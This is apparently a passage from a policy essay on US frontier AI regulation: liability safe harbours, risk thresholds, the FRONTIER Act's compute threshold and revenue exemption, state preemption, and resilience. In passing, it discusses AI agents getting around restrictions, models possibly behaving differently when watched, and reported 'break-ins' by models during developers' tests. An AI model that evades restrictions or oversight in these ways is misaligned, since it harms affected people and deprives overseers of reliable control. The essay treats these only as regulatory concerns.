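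The value of such a bargain depends on what developers must do in return. Section 230 gave platforms immunity without requiring any safety work. Makers of the riskiest medical devices, by contrast, get protection only after the FDA's strictest review. A requirement to publish documents is much closer to Section 230, since developers already publish most of them.

Ball sensibly limits the protection to customers' misuse. This resembles the distinction courts have begun to draw between what users post and how a platform works. The hard cases are those where the developer could have foreseen the misuse, as when drivers using Autopilot stopped watching the road. A certificate could count as evidence of care that a victim may rebut, and it could expire when the model changes. Developers would have less certainty, but they would still have a reason to fix faults the certifier had missed.

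### Setting a failure limit in advance

Regulators could also set limits on acceptable risk before a developer finishes its model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should set these limits. But they find the risks too hard to estimate reliably, so for now they would have companies use the limits to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, then base most decisions on those capabilities.

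This caution fits the earlier cases. AECL's unjustified estimate for the Therac-25 was worthless, whereas European drone rules use the rate at which an operator loses control of the drone, which engineers can measure.

A similar limit for AI might cap how often an agent gets around a restriction. If the cap were ten per million tasks and customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, a developer at the limit would see about 100 such events daily, enough to notice quickly if the rate doubled. However, the developer would have to detect them all, and still wouldn't learn how often a minor breach leads to a disaster. An AI model, unlike a falling drone, might also behave differently when it is being watched.

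### Will early rules fix the wrong thing?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains a likely mistake of this kind. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but may not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in just over two years, and the Act will no longer cover it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains, but they are a reason to lower the threshold, which the bill does not allow.

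This problem could be fixed with a few words and does not show that Congress should wait. Rules that name a number or a technique are the most likely to go out of date. Lawmakers need to know much less about how future models will work to require companies to register, report incidents and admit inspectors. The early rules that went wrong, on airbags and children's privacy, gave more specific instructions.

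Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, most of its rules would begin around the end of 2028.

### Incumbents and the states

Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, so regulation may protect them from competition. Evidence from medical devices supports this, since inexperienced firms responded most when the FDA relaxed its rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer that the act covers only a handful of companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin says start-ups could spend their time building new technology instead.

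But the exemption may go too far. A developer with $3 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending could build a model as capable as any rival's, yet it would not need an evaluator to judge its safeguards. Shavell's analysis weighs against the exemption, since companies that could not pay for a disaster have the weakest financial reason to prevent one. It would make more sense to base the requirement on the model's abilities than on the developer's revenue.

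Incumbents may also lobby for weak rules. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

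Preemption has caused the most trouble. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft in June that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance.

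The July bill preserved general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The sponsors' case for a single standard is reasonable, since a model is the same product in every state. But developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If the ban on state rules began at once, there could be a gap with neither state nor federal duties in force, the same risk that the SELF DRIVE Act poses for automated cars. A federal minimum avoids the gap but causes some duplication.

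### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will spread at the slower pace at which people and organisations change. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a hospital's ability to keep working through a cyberattack may matter more than a better licence for the model used in the attack.

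Resilience has a great advantage over proposals that depend on controlling a developer, because it also works against downloaded and foreign models. Nuclear engineers relied on the same idea when they built containment for accidents that their other safeguards failed to prevent. If organisations adopt AI slowly, governments also have more time to learn which rules they need.

But in the July break-ins, the models acted during their developers' own tests, so the break-ins did not depend on slow-moving customers. Some harms, such as a pandemic, are also much easier to prevent than to withstand. If hospitals and banks pay for all the defences, developers have less reason to make their models safe. Legal authority can also improve resilience. If a regulator had helped Anthropic choose who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the regulator could have included a small hospital that was not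 an important customer of any company.
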